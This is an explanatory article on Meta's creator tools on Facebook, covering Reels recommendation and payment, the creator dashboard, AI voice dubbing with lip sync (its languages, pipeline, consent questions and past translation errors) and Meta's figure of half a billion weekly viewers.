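# Meta's Creator Assistant and AI-translated Reels on Facebook

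## Creators, Reels and performance data on Facebook before June 2026

Creator Assistant is a chatbot for Facebook creators, people who publish regularly to an audience, often for income. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched it on June 4, 2026, and said the same day that more than half a billion people on Facebook watch AI-translated videos each week. In those videos, software has replaced the original speech with a translation in an imitation of the speaker's voice. Meta built the translation product for creators too. A creator, such as a cook who films recipes, publishes on Facebook from a Page, which is a public presence separate from a personal account, or from a personal profile switched to "professional mode".

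More than 2 billion people use Facebook every day, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Still, Fortune (2025) reported that Facebook had trouble attracting creators, even though Instagram had a healthy creator community, and that TikTok remained their most popular destination. In January 2025 Meta offered a $5,000 bonus to creators who already had a presence on other social platforms. Its later payments and tools for creators were part of the same effort to attract them.

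### How a Reel reaches people who do not follow its maker

A Reel is a short video on Facebook or Instagram. Meta added the format to Facebook in 2021. Most people who see a Reel have never heard of its creator and see it because Facebook's software picked it for them.

In the 2010s Facebook mainly showed people what their friends had posted. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans were spending only 17% of their Facebook time on friends' content and more than half on video, and that Reels was the most-used part of Facebook. The court took these figures from exhibits that Meta supplied. Meta had a stake in them because its defense against a monopoly charge was that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for the same viewers.

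Figures that Meta publishes outside court show the same pattern, though less strongly. Meta calls a post "connected" if it comes from an account the user has friended or followed, or from a group the user has joined, and "unconnected" otherwise. Unconnected posts made up 39.0% of US views in the Feed, the scrolling list on Facebook's home page, in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Friends' posts made up about 20%. These figures exclude advertisements and views outside the Feed, so they probably understate how much viewing on Facebook starts with a recommendation. The unconnected share is higher for Reels. The court called Reels "entirely unconnected", which is a slight overstatement, because the reels Facebook considers showing a person can include some from accounts they follow, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels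 AI system*.

The software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees is the recommendation system. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a page last updated in March 2025, sets out how it works in the Video tab, where reels appear beside longer videos:

1. The system gathers videos that might interest this particular person, going partly by what the person has recently watched.
2. A small, fast model cuts the pool to about 1,000.
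3. Other models predict what the person would do with each video. Would she watch for more than 30 seconds? Would she like it, comment on it, send it to a friend, hide it or report it?
4. The system works out a relevance score for the top 200 and puts the highest scores first. Separate checks then apply Meta's rules on harmful content.

Engagement is what viewers do with a post, such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing. The system ranks a video by how much engagement it expects the video to get. It bases that prediction partly on the engagement the video has already had, including how often people have shared it and how long they have watched it on average. The behavior of early viewers therefore affects how many later viewers a reel gets.

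A large following still helps, because the system also considers whose videos a person has liked, shared and commented on before. But a large following guarantees little, because a reel's reach (the number of people who see it) depends on how the system rates it for each person against everything else they could watch at that moment.

A creator's reach can also change when the creator has changed nothing. Meta says its models and the signals they use change frequently, and its list of predictions doesn't give the weight of each one. In the second quarter of 2026, time spent on Facebook video rose by more than 10% in the US and Canada, which Meta attributed to better ranking. Some creators there presumably saw their numbers rise that quarter for reasons unrelated to their work.

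### How Facebook pays creators

Monetization means earning money from posts. Creators can do this through sponsorships, subscriptions or direct payments from Facebook. Since October 2024, Facebook has made these payments mainly through a program called Facebook Content Monetization.

The program replaced three separate schemes, which covered ads in longer videos, ads on Reels, and a bonus for posts that performed well. Each had its own entry rules and sign-up. Only about a third of the creators who earned money from Facebook used more than one of them, according to Meta's *Monetize More Content with Facebook’s New Streamlined Program* (2024). The merged program covers Reels, longer videos, photos, text posts and Stories, which are posts that vanish after 24 hours. Meta first invited one million creators who were already earning money.

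Payment depends on what Meta calls qualified views. Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026) lists twelve reasons why a view may earn nothing. For example, the person may have watched for less than five seconds or already watched in that session, the video may be shorter than ten seconds, or the post may have broken Meta's rules. The dashboard shows an earnings rate, the approximate payment per 1,000 qualified views. In a hypothetical example, a reel with 60,000 qualified views out of 100,000 would earn about $12 at a rate of 20 cents.

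Longer watch time can raise the rate, which also varies with the region where people watch. Meta also says that original work is more likely to be recommended and to earn more. It does not disclose how it weighs these factors or calculates an individual payment, as Cinque (2026) pointed out in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*. Cinque, a communications researcher at Deakin University in Australia, also distinguishes three decisions that outsiders tend to confuse: whether a post may stay on Facebook, how widely the system recommends it, and whether it earns money. A post can be allowed to stay without being widely recommended or earning money.

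The program is open by invitation only, and in August 2026 Cinque found no public criteria for who gets an invitation. Creators can fill in a form to express interest. Meta's page for the program, *Facebook Content Monetization*, says open enrollment will come "in the near future". When the program began in October 2024, Meta said that open enrollment would not come before 2025.

Creators who are already popular on other platforms have one quicker way into the program. A scheme that Meta launched in the US and Canada in March 2026 gives those who are new to Facebook or returning to it immediate access, extra reach for their reels and three months of guaranteed pay. Creators with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube get $1,000 a month, and those with more than a million get $3,000. Meta extended the scheme to Brazil in November 2026, with lower payments and lower entry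 requirements (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands Creator Fast Track program to Brazil*). Brazilian applicants need 20,000 followers on one of those platforms and 30,000 video views in the previous 30 days. They must not have posted a Facebook Reel in the last six months, and once accepted they must post at least 20 original ones in every 30-day period.

Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, the latest year with a published total. Meta announced the figure in March 2026 in *Creator Fast Track* (2026) and called it a record, 35% above the year before, which implies about $2.2 billion for 2024. Reels accounted for 60% of the payments. Meta also said the number of creators earning more than $10,000 a year from Facebook had grown by over 30%, but it didn't say how many creators earned that much or how many shared the $3 billion, so a typical creator's earnings can't be worked out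 from the total.

### What the dashboard already showed

Creators follow all this in a part of Facebook that Meta called the Professional Dashboard until 2026. It works in the Facebook app and on the web, though most creators use the app. Meta had been adding to it for years. In November 2023, with *Helping Creators Test Content and Earn Rewards* (2023), it lengthened the record of each creator's posts from 28 days to 90 and began to show how many of the people a reel reached were followers. A year later, in *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024), it made views the main measure for every kind of post. By the spring of 2026 a creator could look up the following:

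| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Views | Times a reel played, or times a photo, text post or Story appeared on a screen, repeats included |
| Reach | People who saw the post; for Reels, split into followers and non-followers |
| 3-second and 1-minute views | Plays that lasted at least that long |
| View rate | How many viewers stayed with a reel instead of scrolling past |
| Watch time | Total time the video played, replays included |
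| Retention | A graph of how many viewers were still watching at each point in the video |
| Distribution score | How a reel did compared with the same creator's other reels |
| Engagement | Reactions, comments, shares and similar responses |
| Net followers | Followers gained minus followers lost |
| Qualified views | Views that may earn money |
| Earnings and earnings rate | Money earned, and the approximate amount per 1,000 qualified views |

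A post can have more views than viewers. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* gives the example of someone who looks at the same post every morning for a week, which counts as seven views but one viewer.

Meta introduced view rate and a chart of views over time in the summer of 2025. Its *Professional Dashboard on Web Gets a Refresh* (2025) presents them as a way to find out what works and then "replicate the magic". The measures alone are not enough to do that. Suppose a baker's reels usually get 5,000 views, but one about rye bread gets 80,000. The dashboard shows that nine in ten of the people the reel reached do not follow her, its view rate was well above her average, half the viewers watched to the end, and 600 people shared it.

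She now knows a good deal about how the reel performed but very little about why. Viewers may have wanted to learn about rye bread, or they may have liked the opening shot of a knife cracking the crust and would have watched a video about any loaf. A popular baking group may have shared the video, or Meta may have changed its ranking that week in a way that favored videos of that length. All of these explanations fit the figures, so filming a series on rye would be a guess. She also cannot assume that the high retention caused the high reach, because each affects the other. When people watch to the end, the system shows the reel more widely, and the system also favors showing it to people who are likely to watch to the end.

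Facebook did offer one tool that could settle small questions of this kind. Since 2023, creators have been able to give a single reel up to four different captions or cover images and let Facebook find out which does best. Because the video stays the same, a clear win for one version probably comes from the caption or image. The tool cannot compare different subjects, such as rye bread and sourdough, or different opening shots.

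### The first Creator Studio and its closure

Many creators had earlier used Creator Studio for this work. Facebook launched it in 2017 as a separate tool for creators and publishers to schedule posts, answer messages and study their results across several Pages, and later on Instagram too. It already had much of the data the dashboard would show, including 3-second and 1-minute views, retention curves, earnings, and the number of viewers who returned from one week to the next, according to Podcast Movement's *Creator Insights on Facebook and Instagram*.

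In late 2022, Meta began showing users a notice that Creator Studio was "going away soon". The notice directed them to Meta Business Suite, a broader tool for running Facebook Pages and Instagram business accounts. Meta said it was making the change to bring its creator tools "together in one place", TechRadar reported. By March 2023, Creator Studio redirected all users to Business Suite.

Most functions carried over from Creator Studio to Business Suite. Sonnenberg (2023), in *How to Manage Facebook and Instagram Accounts After Creator Studio Sunsets*, went through them one by one for marketers and found a handful missing or worse. Creator Studio had shown when a Page's audience was active over a day or a week, while Business Suite only suggested a few time slots for posting. Business Suite also lacked the link to Meta's marketplace for paid partnerships with brands. A collection of trending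 posts, meant to give people ideas, had moved to the Professional Dashboard, so creators had to look in two places. An advantage of Business Suite was that it could publish a reel to Facebook and Instagram together.

How much creators minded is hard to establish. Sonnenberg wrote only that the decision "may be an unpopular one among marketers". The trade site Social Media Today sounded more weary than angry, and remarked that Meta seemed to push everyone to a new Page management app every couple of years. Meta itself stated the complaint most plainly, three years later. In *Your Creator Tools, Reimagined* (2026), it wrote that creators "miss having a dedicated space" and conceded that the Professional Dashboard had tried to serve creators and businesses with the same "one-size-fits-all experience". Meta was announcing a new app under the old Creator Studio name, so it had reason to speak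 well of the old one. The complaint is still believable, since Business Suite and the Professional Dashboard both put a person who films recipes in the same tool as a shop that buys advertisements. Meta said it would split the Professional Dashboard over the following months into a Business Dashboard and a Creator Dashboard.

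## How Meta dubs Reels into other languages, 2024 to 2026

Meta uses AI to dub reels for viewers who don't speak the original language, such as English speakers watching a reel in Spanish. The dubbing, which Meta calls AI translation, imitates the creator's voice. Creators can add lip syncing, which alters the video so that the speaker's mouth matches the dubbed speech.

### The languages, batch by batch

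Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the feature at the company's Connect conference in September 2024. His demonstration seemed to work but did not appear to be live, according to Engadget's *Meta will use AI to create lip-synced translations of creators' Reels*. The feature was still an experiment, and Meta (2024) said it was starting with a small group. Meta was testing it with creators in Latin America and the United States, in English and Spanish only, according to the press release quoted in Slator's *Zuckerberg Launches AI Dubbing and Speech Translation at Meta Developer Conference*.

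Meta (2025) announced the general release eleven months later in *Expanding Meta AI Translations for Creators on Facebook and Instagram*, again with only English and Spanish. It has since added more languages in batches and logs them at the top of another post, *Discover Reels From Around the World With Meta AI Translation* (Meta, 2025).

| Date | Languages | Platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 25, 2024 | English and Spanish, as a small test | Facebook and Instagram |
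| August 19, 2025 | English and Spanish, general release | Facebook and Instagram |
| October 9, 2025 | Hindi and Portuguese | Facebook and Instagram |
| January 16, 2026 | Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Kannada | Facebook and Instagram |
| June 4, 2026 | Arabic, Indonesian, French, Thai and Vietnamese, promised "soon" | Facebook |
| July 14, 2026 | French, German, Italian, Japanese and Korean | Instagram |

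Six of the first nine languages are Indian, and India is Instagram's largest market. Meta amended the January entry four days after posting it to add platforms, so one of the two apps may have received that batch slightly later.

Meta's log has no entry announcing the five languages promised for Facebook in June. Its July 14 entry lists only the original nine as existing languages, though that entry concerns Instagram. In July, Social Media Today's *Instagram Reels adds more AI translations* reported that the Facebook languages were "rolling out", as did Kata (2026), in *Meta Expands AI Voice Translation for Reels to 5 New Languages*, on a marketing-software company's blog. The two articles may amount to one report, since both print "Bahasa, Indonesian" as if it were two languages, when Bahasa Indonesia is the Indonesian name for Indonesian.

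In July, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the tool supported 14 languages, while a Meta press release gave 18. Social Media Today reported both figures without reconciling them, but they could both be right if Mosseri counted Instagram alone and Meta counted both apps. The original nine languages plus Instagram's five make 14. The Facebook batch adds four more, since French is in both batches, for a total of 18. Meta therefore seems to have counted the promised languages as supported by mid-July, about six weeks after it announced them, though they may not have reached every eligible creator by then.

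### How software dubs a video

Suppose a cook films a one-minute reel in Spanish. To dub it into English, software has to recognize her words, translate them, speak the translation in her voice and fit the new speech into the same minute. If she wants lip syncing, it also has to redraw her mouth.

Speech recognition turns the sound into written words. Researchers measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke. At 150 words a minute, an error rate of 5% would mean seven or eight mistakes in the cook's reel. Some would change the recipe, though most might do no harm. In Latin American Spanish, *cocer* (to boil) and *coser* (to sew) sound the same, and only the surrounding words show which she means. Music and clattering pans hide some of the speech and make mistakes more likely. When two people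 talk at once, the software also has to work out who said what.

The translation step can go wrong even with a perfect transcript. A *torta* is a sandwich in Mexico and a cake in Argentina, and a system that translates from the words alone can't use the video to tell which is meant. Speech recognition errors can also carry over into the translation. If the transcript has *coser* ("to sew") instead of *cocer* ("to cook"), the system may produce a fluent but wrong English sentence about sewing beans, unless it uses the context to correct the error.

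To imitate a person's voice, a speech generator needs a recording of them and the text to speak. One common method converts the recording into numbers that represent features such as pitch and timbre, then generates new speech to match. Recent systems can do this from a few seconds of audio, so a single reel may contain enough. The cook's delivery is harder to copy than the sound of her voice. If she slows down to stress a warning about the salt, the dub should slow down for it too, but the warning may come at a different place in the English sentence.

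The new speech also has to fit the original video. If a sentence takes six seconds in Spanish and its translation takes seven, the system can choose a shorter wording, speak faster, or continue into the pause that follows. These fixes can lose some detail or make the cook sound hurried. Without them, the voice falls behind the picture, and she tells viewers to add the salt when it is already in the pot. The software must also remove the Spanish voice from the soundtrack while keeping the sizzle of the pan, which gets harder as the background gets louder.

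Lip syncing changes the picture to fit the sound. For each frame, a model generates a new mouth from the speaker's face and the speech that plays at that moment. The lips close at the start of the English word "milk" but never in the Spanish *leche*, so without lip syncing an attentive viewer can see the mismatch. When a spoon is in front of the mouth or the speaker's face is turned sideways, the model has less of the face to use.

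Meta's researchers had published work on most of these steps before the product existed. Their 2023 model, SeamlessM4T, accepted speech in about 100 languages and produced speech in 36. It wrote out the translation as text, converted the text into short codes for speech sounds, and turned the codes into audio. The researchers combined these steps in one model partly to limit the errors that build up when separate programs run in sequence. The resulting voice was not the speaker's own. SeamlessExpressive, a companion model from later that year, preserved the speaker's vocal style, pace and pauses, but only for English, Spanish, French, German, Italian and Mandarin.

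### What Meta has not described

Meta's announcements do not connect the dubbing on Reels to either of those models. As published, the two could not handle all of the dubbing, because SeamlessExpressive did not cover Hindi or Portuguese and neither model changes the speaker's mouth movements in the video.

Meta's announcements mostly describe the result. Meta says that Meta AI "mimics the sound and tone of a creator's voice", and lip syncing matches the mouth to the translated audio. Meta does not name the models or their training data. It also does not say whether speech recognition and translation are separate steps, or what happens when a translation runs too long. It gives no error rate for any language, so creators cannot tell whether a dub into Kannada is likely to be as accurate as one into Spanish.

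Press reports fill few of these gaps. Engadget's *Meta's AI voice translation feature rolls out globally* reported in August 2025 that the tool "trains on your original voice". That could mean that the software copies the voice from the reel it is translating, or that Meta builds a lasting model of each creator's voice. A creator who accepts the first might object to the second. The Express Tribune's *Meta's AI expands real-time lip-synced translation for Reels* attributed a few technical details to Meta's blog post on the January 2026 languages, including the use of both on-device and cloud models. Meta's log entry for that expansion doesn't include these details, and the description would fit many translation products.

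### One reel, from the creator's switch to the viewer's screen

Before publishing on Facebook, the cook selects "Translate your voice with Meta AI", turns translation on and decides whether to add lip syncing. Creators can select two languages per translation, according to Social Media Today. She can also ask to review the dub before anyone else sees it. Otherwise, the English version goes out before she has heard it.

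If she asks for a review, Facebook notifies her when the dub is ready. She can approve or reject it from the notification or the dashboard, and neither choice affects the Spanish original. On Instagram, the procedure is nearly the same. Creators pick the languages under "translation settings" and then publish or discard the result, as Instagram's *Expanding Translations to More Languages to Help You Reach Bigger Audiences* explains.

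When the cook reviews the dub, she can judge whether the voice sounds like hers and whether the mouth looks natural. But if she speaks no English, she can't tell whether "boil the beans" has been mistranslated as "sew the beans." She would need to check with a friend who speaks both languages or with another translation program. Creators who don't speak the new language gain the most from dubbing, but they are also the least able to check it.

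A viewer whose preferred language is English then automatically gets the English version, labeled "Translated with Meta AI". Meta says it labels every translated reel clearly, while 9to5Mac described the label as "a subtle indicator". To hear the cook's real voice, the viewer has to open the reel's three-dot menu, go to the audio and language section and select "Don't translate". Viewers can set this for particular languages, so someone who speaks both Spanish and English could keep Spanish reels in Spanish and still get Hindi ones in English.

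Once the dub is out, the dashboard splits the reel's views by language, and the cook can remove the translation at any time.

Dubbing a Reel doesn't translate the text on screen. If a cook lists her ingredients in a Spanish text sticker, the list stays in Spanish. In October 2025, Instagram promised that creators would soon be able to have text and caption stickers translated automatically.

Since August 2025, creators with a Facebook Page have also been able to upload up to 20 of their own dubbed audio tracks to a single reel through Meta Business Suite, an option for those who don't trust the software or need a language it lacks. Creators can add, replace or remove tracks after publishing. A human translator's Thai dub could therefore reach Facebook viewers months before Meta promised machine dubbing in Thai. At the time, most YouTube creators could only use that platform's automatic dubs,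 according to Slator's *Creators Now Get Free AI Dubbing on Facebook and Instagram*.

### Limits on who can use it and on what

The tool is free. Facebook creators need at least 1,000 followers and either a Page or a profile in professional mode. On Instagram, it is open to every public account.

Meta recommends the dubbing tool for videos in which someone talks to the camera. It advises creators to face forward, speak clearly, keep their mouths uncovered, and avoid too much background noise or music. On Facebook the tool handles up to two speakers, who should not talk over each other. Instagram allowed only one speaker in October 2025 and promised to support more. By 2026 its limit was also two, according to *Meta AI Reel Translation* (2026), a guide from Inro, which sells Instagram marketing software. These limits suit a video of a cook explaining a recipe in a quiet kitchen, but not a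 street interview or a family arguing over dinner.

The August 2025 release covered countries where Meta AI was available, but 9to5Mac quoted a list of exceptions: the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, South Korea, Australia, Turkey, Nigeria and South Africa, plus the US states of Texas and Illinois. According to Kata's reading of Meta's eligibility page, the EU, the UK and Brazil were off the list by July 2026, but the others remained. Instagram therefore began offering Korean dubbing while South Korea was still excluded.

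Meta's announcements do not explain the exceptions. State law is a likely reason for those in Illinois and Texas. Both states require companies to get consent before collecting a person's voiceprint, a record of the features that identify a voice. Meta also has reason to be careful there because it has paid $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas to settle facial recognition cases.

### Mistakes in Meta's written translations

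Meta has automatically translated written posts for much longer than it has dubbed videos, and some of its mistakes have caused public controversy. The cases below are relevant to dubbing because it also depends on machine translation, though none of them involved dubbing. Meta has not said whether the two products share any models.

On July 15, 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada on Facebook and Instagram mourning the death of an actress. In the automatic English translation, it was Siddaramaiah who had "passed away", as Capital Business' *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* (2025) reported. He complained that such translations distorted facts and misled users. His government asked Meta to switch off automatic translation from Kannada until it became reliable, according to The News Minute's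 *Meta apologises for faulty Kannada translation after Siddaramaiah flags issue*.

Meta apologized on July 17 and said it had fixed an issue that "briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation", according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). The statement did not address the request to switch the feature off, and it mentioned only one inaccurate translation, whereas The News Minute reported several. Meta had added Kannada to its translation software in 2018 as one of 24 new languages, and warned in *Expanding automatic machine translation to more languages* (2018) that many of the new systems were "at an early stage". Six months after the apology, Meta added Kannada to its dubbing tool.

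The Thai case had more serious consequences. On July 28, 2020, the birthday of King Maha Vajiralongkorn, the public broadcaster Thai PBS put an English caption on a live video of a candle-lighting ceremony in the king's honor. Facebook's software translated the caption into Thai as an insult. Thai law punishes negative statements about the monarchy with up to 15 years in prison, so the Thai press avoided printing the exact wording, which is therefore hard to find, according to Slator's *Thai Machine Translation Leads to Mistranslation of Social Media Facebook Post*.

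Facebook offered the Thai people a profound apology and said the error was technical. *Facebook offers sincere apology to the Thai people over auto-translate error*, from Thai PBS World, the English-language service of the broadcaster involved, reports that Facebook switched off English-to-Thai translation while its engineers worked on the quality. The Thaiger's *Facebook faux pas* adds that this applied to Instagram as well. Within a week, Thailand's digital minister was threatening legal action. The Star's *Thai minister threatens Facebook with legal action over restriction requests* (2020) shows that the minister also complained that Facebook was not complying with government requests to restrict content.

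Similar errors have occurred in other languages. In January 2020 Facebook rendered the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping, as "Mr Shithole" in English translations of Burmese posts on the official page of Myanmar's head of government. Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct the error, according to Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as 'Mr Shithole'* (2020). In 2023 Instagram inserted the word "terrorists" into translations of profiles that contained the word "Palestinian" and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God", according to 404 Media's *Instagram 'Sincerely Apologizes' For Inserting 'Terrorist' Into Palestinian Bio Translations*.

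A few notorious errors show that a bad translation can reverse the meaning of a harmless post. Meta sometimes learned of the problem only after it had harmed an important person or institution, and a cook with 3,000 followers has less chance of getting a bad translation noticed. These cases can't show how often translations go wrong, because Facebook offered translation in more than 4,500 language pairs by 2018 and correct translations don't make the news. Machine translation has also improved since 2020.

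Dubbing could make this kind of error worse. If Siddaramaiah had spoken his condolences in a reel and the dub had mistranslated them the same way, English-speaking viewers would have heard him announce his own death in what sounded like his voice.

### How the dubs sound

Published evidence on the quality of Meta's dubs consists mostly of impressions. Social Media Today wrote that the lip syncing "can sometimes look a little off", even when the dub gets the basic message across. Kata said much the same and advised creators to review each translation before it is published. Neither described a test, such as asking bilingual viewers to compare a set of dubs with the originals.

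Creators have made more specific complaints about YouTube, which began rolling out automatic dubbing in December 2024. According to Slator, they called its dubs "emotionless" and "robotic", and reported poor translations and voices of the wrong gender. Meta's system imitates the speaker's voice, so it should be less likely to use a voice of the wrong gender. But its dubs can still sound flat if they miss the speaker's emphasis, and imitating the voice doesn't make the translation more accurate.

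Maginative's *Instagram and Facebook Can Now Clone, Dub and Lip-Sync Your Voice* reports that many people who complained about YouTube's dubs preferred subtitles. It also describes "something uncanny" in hearing a familiar creator speak a language that the creator doesn't know. That objection applies more strongly to Meta's product, because a better imitation is stranger to hear. It may matter less to the people a dubbed reel mostly reaches, since they have never heard the creator's original voice.

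### Consent to imitate a voice

In July 2026 the talent agency CAA demanded that no third party use anyone's likeness or voice "without clear, documented consent". It was responding to Meta's new AI image maker, not to dubbing (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out of the image maker.

Dubbing meets part of CAA's demand because the creator has to turn it on and can remove the result. CAA also wanted people to be able to set restrictions and monitor how others use their likeness. In its dubbing announcements, Meta does not say how long it keeps a recording or model of a creator's voice, or whether it uses the voice for anything else. It also does not address other people who speak in a reel. If the cook interviews a bean farmer, she decides whether software will imitate his voice and alter his mouth movements,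 and the steps Meta describes do not include getting his consent.

People can also share a dub outside Facebook, where the label and the "Don't translate" setting may not carry over. Meta's researchers prepared for this in 2023 by adding an inaudible watermark to speech from their Seamless models so that software could identify it as machine-made. Meta's announcements about dubbed reels mention only the visible label.

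## The half a billion weekly viewers, January to June 2026

Meta gave an audience figure for AI-translated videos three times in the first half of 2026. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, gave the first two to investors in the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) and the *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The third appeared in the launch announcement, *Introducing Creator Assistant, Plus More Languages For AI Translations on Facebook*.

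| Date in 2026 | Meta's words | App | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 28 | "hundreds of millions of people watching AI translated videos every day" | Not specified | Day |
| April 29 | "Over half a billion users on each of Facebook and Instagram" | Facebook and Instagram, separately | Week |
| June 4 | "Over half a billion users on Facebook are now watching AI-translated videos weekly" | Facebook | Week |

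Meta's *2026*, a blog post from January, repeated the first figure in almost the same words and again did not name an app.

The June figure was already five weeks old. In April, Li had told investors that translated videos had more than half a billion weekly viewers on Facebook and more than half a billion on Instagram. The June announcement left out Instagram because it was about Facebook. The two apps' combined weekly audience could have been anywhere from half a billion to more than a billion people, depending on how many watched on both.

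Some coverage replaced Meta's word "videos" with "Reels". The Next Web's *Meta launches an AI assistant* uses the heading "Half a billion viewers for translated Reels", but the paragraph below it refers to AI-translated videos, as Meta's own sentence does. The change is understandable, since Meta's sentence comes in a passage about Reels translations and the dubbing tool works on reels. The broader word could still matter, because in April Li spoke of "auto-translating and dubbing videos", which could mean one process or two. If some videos get only translated captions and Meta counts them, some of the half billion viewers heard the original voice.

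### Why the three figures do not show growth

"Hundreds of millions" in January and "over half a billion" in April look like growth. The audience may well have grown, but these figures can't show it, mainly because one covers a day and the other a week. A person who watches only on Monday and a person who watches only on Thursday both belong to the weekly audience, so it is normally larger than the audience on any one day. How much larger depends on how often people come back:

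weekly viewers = 7 × average daily viewers ÷ average number of days a week each viewer watches

Suppose that in January 150 million people a day watched translated videos on Facebook, and another 150 million did so on Instagram. Li could fairly have called the total of 300 million "hundreds of millions". If viewers watched on two days a week on average, each app would have had 7 × 150 million ÷ 2 = 525 million weekly viewers, which is "over half a billion". Both of Li's statements would then have been true in the same week, without any growth. Under other assumptions, the audience could have doubled or shrunk by April.

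The figures are also too rounded to show whether the audience grew or shrank. "Hundreds of millions" could mean 200 million or 900 million, and "over half a billion" sets only a minimum. Facebook's weekly audience could have gone from 510 million to 590 million between April and June, or the reverse, and Meta could have used the same words both times. Meta may also have reused the April measurement.

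On its July call, Meta gave no audience figure for translated videos, though it announced other milestones, including 2 billion daily users for Instagram and 500 million monthly users for Threads, its text-based app. The omission doesn't mean the audience for translated videos had fallen, since Meta chooses which figures to publish and had never promised regular updates on this one.

### The share of Facebook's users

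Half a billion weekly viewers is about a quarter of Facebook's more than 2 billion daily users. Their share of weekly users is probably lower, because more people open Facebook at least once in a week than on a single day.

The number of weekly users should be between the daily and monthly numbers. Facebook had about 3.07 billion monthly users at the end of 2023, when Meta still reported that figure. If that is a rough upper limit, half a billion viewers would be between a sixth and a quarter of Facebook's weekly users.

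That is a large audience for a feature that Meta had made generally available less than ten months before the June announcement. But the share of people who watch dubbed videos is a different measure from those videos' share of viewing, because someone who sees one dubbed reel a week counts as much as someone who sees ten a day. Half a billion people would produce 500 million views a week at the first rate and 35 billion at the second.

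### What counts as watching

Meta does not say how long someone must watch a translated video to count as a viewer. The minimum could be three seconds or a minute, as in some of the dashboard's measures, or there could be none. If any play counts, the half billion includes people who scrolled past a dubbed reel within a second.

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in January 2026 that an average of more than 6 million people a day had watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video in December 2025. That figure can't be compared with Meta's "hundreds of millions" a day, because Meta's may include people who watched for only a moment.

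Facebook plays the dub automatically, so most of Meta's viewers probably did not choose it. Meta has not said how many people switch back to the original. Some may understand both languages and leave the setting alone, and others may not notice the dub.

The figure also depends on how many dubbed videos Facebook decides to show. Li told investors in April that Meta was using translation and dubbing to "unlock more inventory", meaning to add to the videos its recommendation system can choose from. For example, a Hindi dub makes a Spanish-language recipe a reasonable recommendation for someone who speaks only Hindi. Meta can therefore enlarge the audience for dubbed videos by recommending more of them, even if nobody asks for them.

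Still, the system favors videos that it predicts people will watch, so it should end up showing fewer dubbed reels if viewers keep abandoning them. An audience of half a billion is therefore some evidence that many people tolerate the dubs. It doesn't show whether they prefer them to subtitles or to similar reels made in their own language.

### How many creators gained, and what they earned

In June, Meta said that "creators across 9 languages" had used translations to reach some of the largest audiences on Reels, but it did not say how many creators there were. A few thousand stars or millions of small creators could have drawn most of the half billion viewers, so small creators can learn little from the figure about what to expect.

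The viewing time she gains may come from other creators. Dubbing lets English speakers follow her recipes, but it also lets her viewers in Mexico watch American and Indian cooks. If people's total time on Facebook doesn't change, every minute they spend on a dubbed reel is taken from another post. Creators as a group then gain no viewing time, although some gain a great deal. Those who teach something visual, such as cooking, may do well. A creator in a language with few competitors, such as Kannada, could lose viewers who previously had less to choose from.

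Earnings may grow more slowly than views, because Facebook's rate per 1,000 qualified views varies with the region where people watch. In an example with invented rates, the cook earns $20 from 100,000 qualified views in the United States at 20 cents per 1,000. A Hindi dub then brings her another 100,000 in India at 4 cents per 1,000, which doubles her views but adds only $4, or 20%, to her earnings. On the April call, Li gave evidence of a real gap between regions, noting that growth in "lower monetizing regions" was holding down the average price of Meta's ads. A creator who dubs from Hindi into English could see her earnings grow faster than her views.

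Sponsors may value the added viewers differently depending on where they sell. A Mexican supermarket that pays a cook to mention its beans gets little from viewers in Ohio, but a kitchen knife maker that sells in Mexico and the United States might pay more for the larger audience.

### Evidence that dubbing widens an audience

Whether dubbing widens an audience depends on how many people would have watched without it. Meta's one claim of this kind came in January, when Li said that dubbing was "already driving incremental time spent on Instagram", meaning time that people would not otherwise have spent there. Technology companies usually measure this by giving a feature to a random group of users and withholding it from another. If the users with dubbing spend longer on the app, dubbing is the likely cause.

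Meta did not describe such an experiment or say how much time dubbing added. On the same call, it gave figures for many other improvements, including a 7% rise in views of ordinary Facebook posts and videos from changes it had made that quarter, and a 20% rise in time spent on Threads. The lack of a figure for dubbing may mean that the effect was small, although Meta does report small effects. In July, it told investors that its largest improvement to the ranking of Reels had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, or 0.15%. Dubbing could have increased viewing time by too little for most creators to notice.

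Li made the claim about Instagram, not Facebook. In April she reported that total video time on Facebook had grown by more than 8% in the first quarter. She discussed dubbing a few paragraphs later but did not say how much of the growth, if any, came from it. She credited improvements in ranking for the growth in the United States and Canada.

The extra time people spend on the app could go to anyone's posts, so it doesn't show that creators who dub reach a wider audience. In July, Instagram said that translations had helped creators reach a wider audience of interested viewers, according to Social Media Today, which called the tool a good opportunity but warned that "results will vary". Instagram's claim is almost certainly true of some creators, since a dub needs to attract only a few viewers who would have skipped the original. It is harder to tell how many viewers a typical creator gains.

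YouTube has published more specific results for creators. In September 2025 it reported that those who uploaded dubbed audio tracks got, on average, more than 25% of their watch time from views in a language other than the video's main one. It also said that the British chef Jamie Oliver's channel had tripled its views with the help of dubbed tracks.

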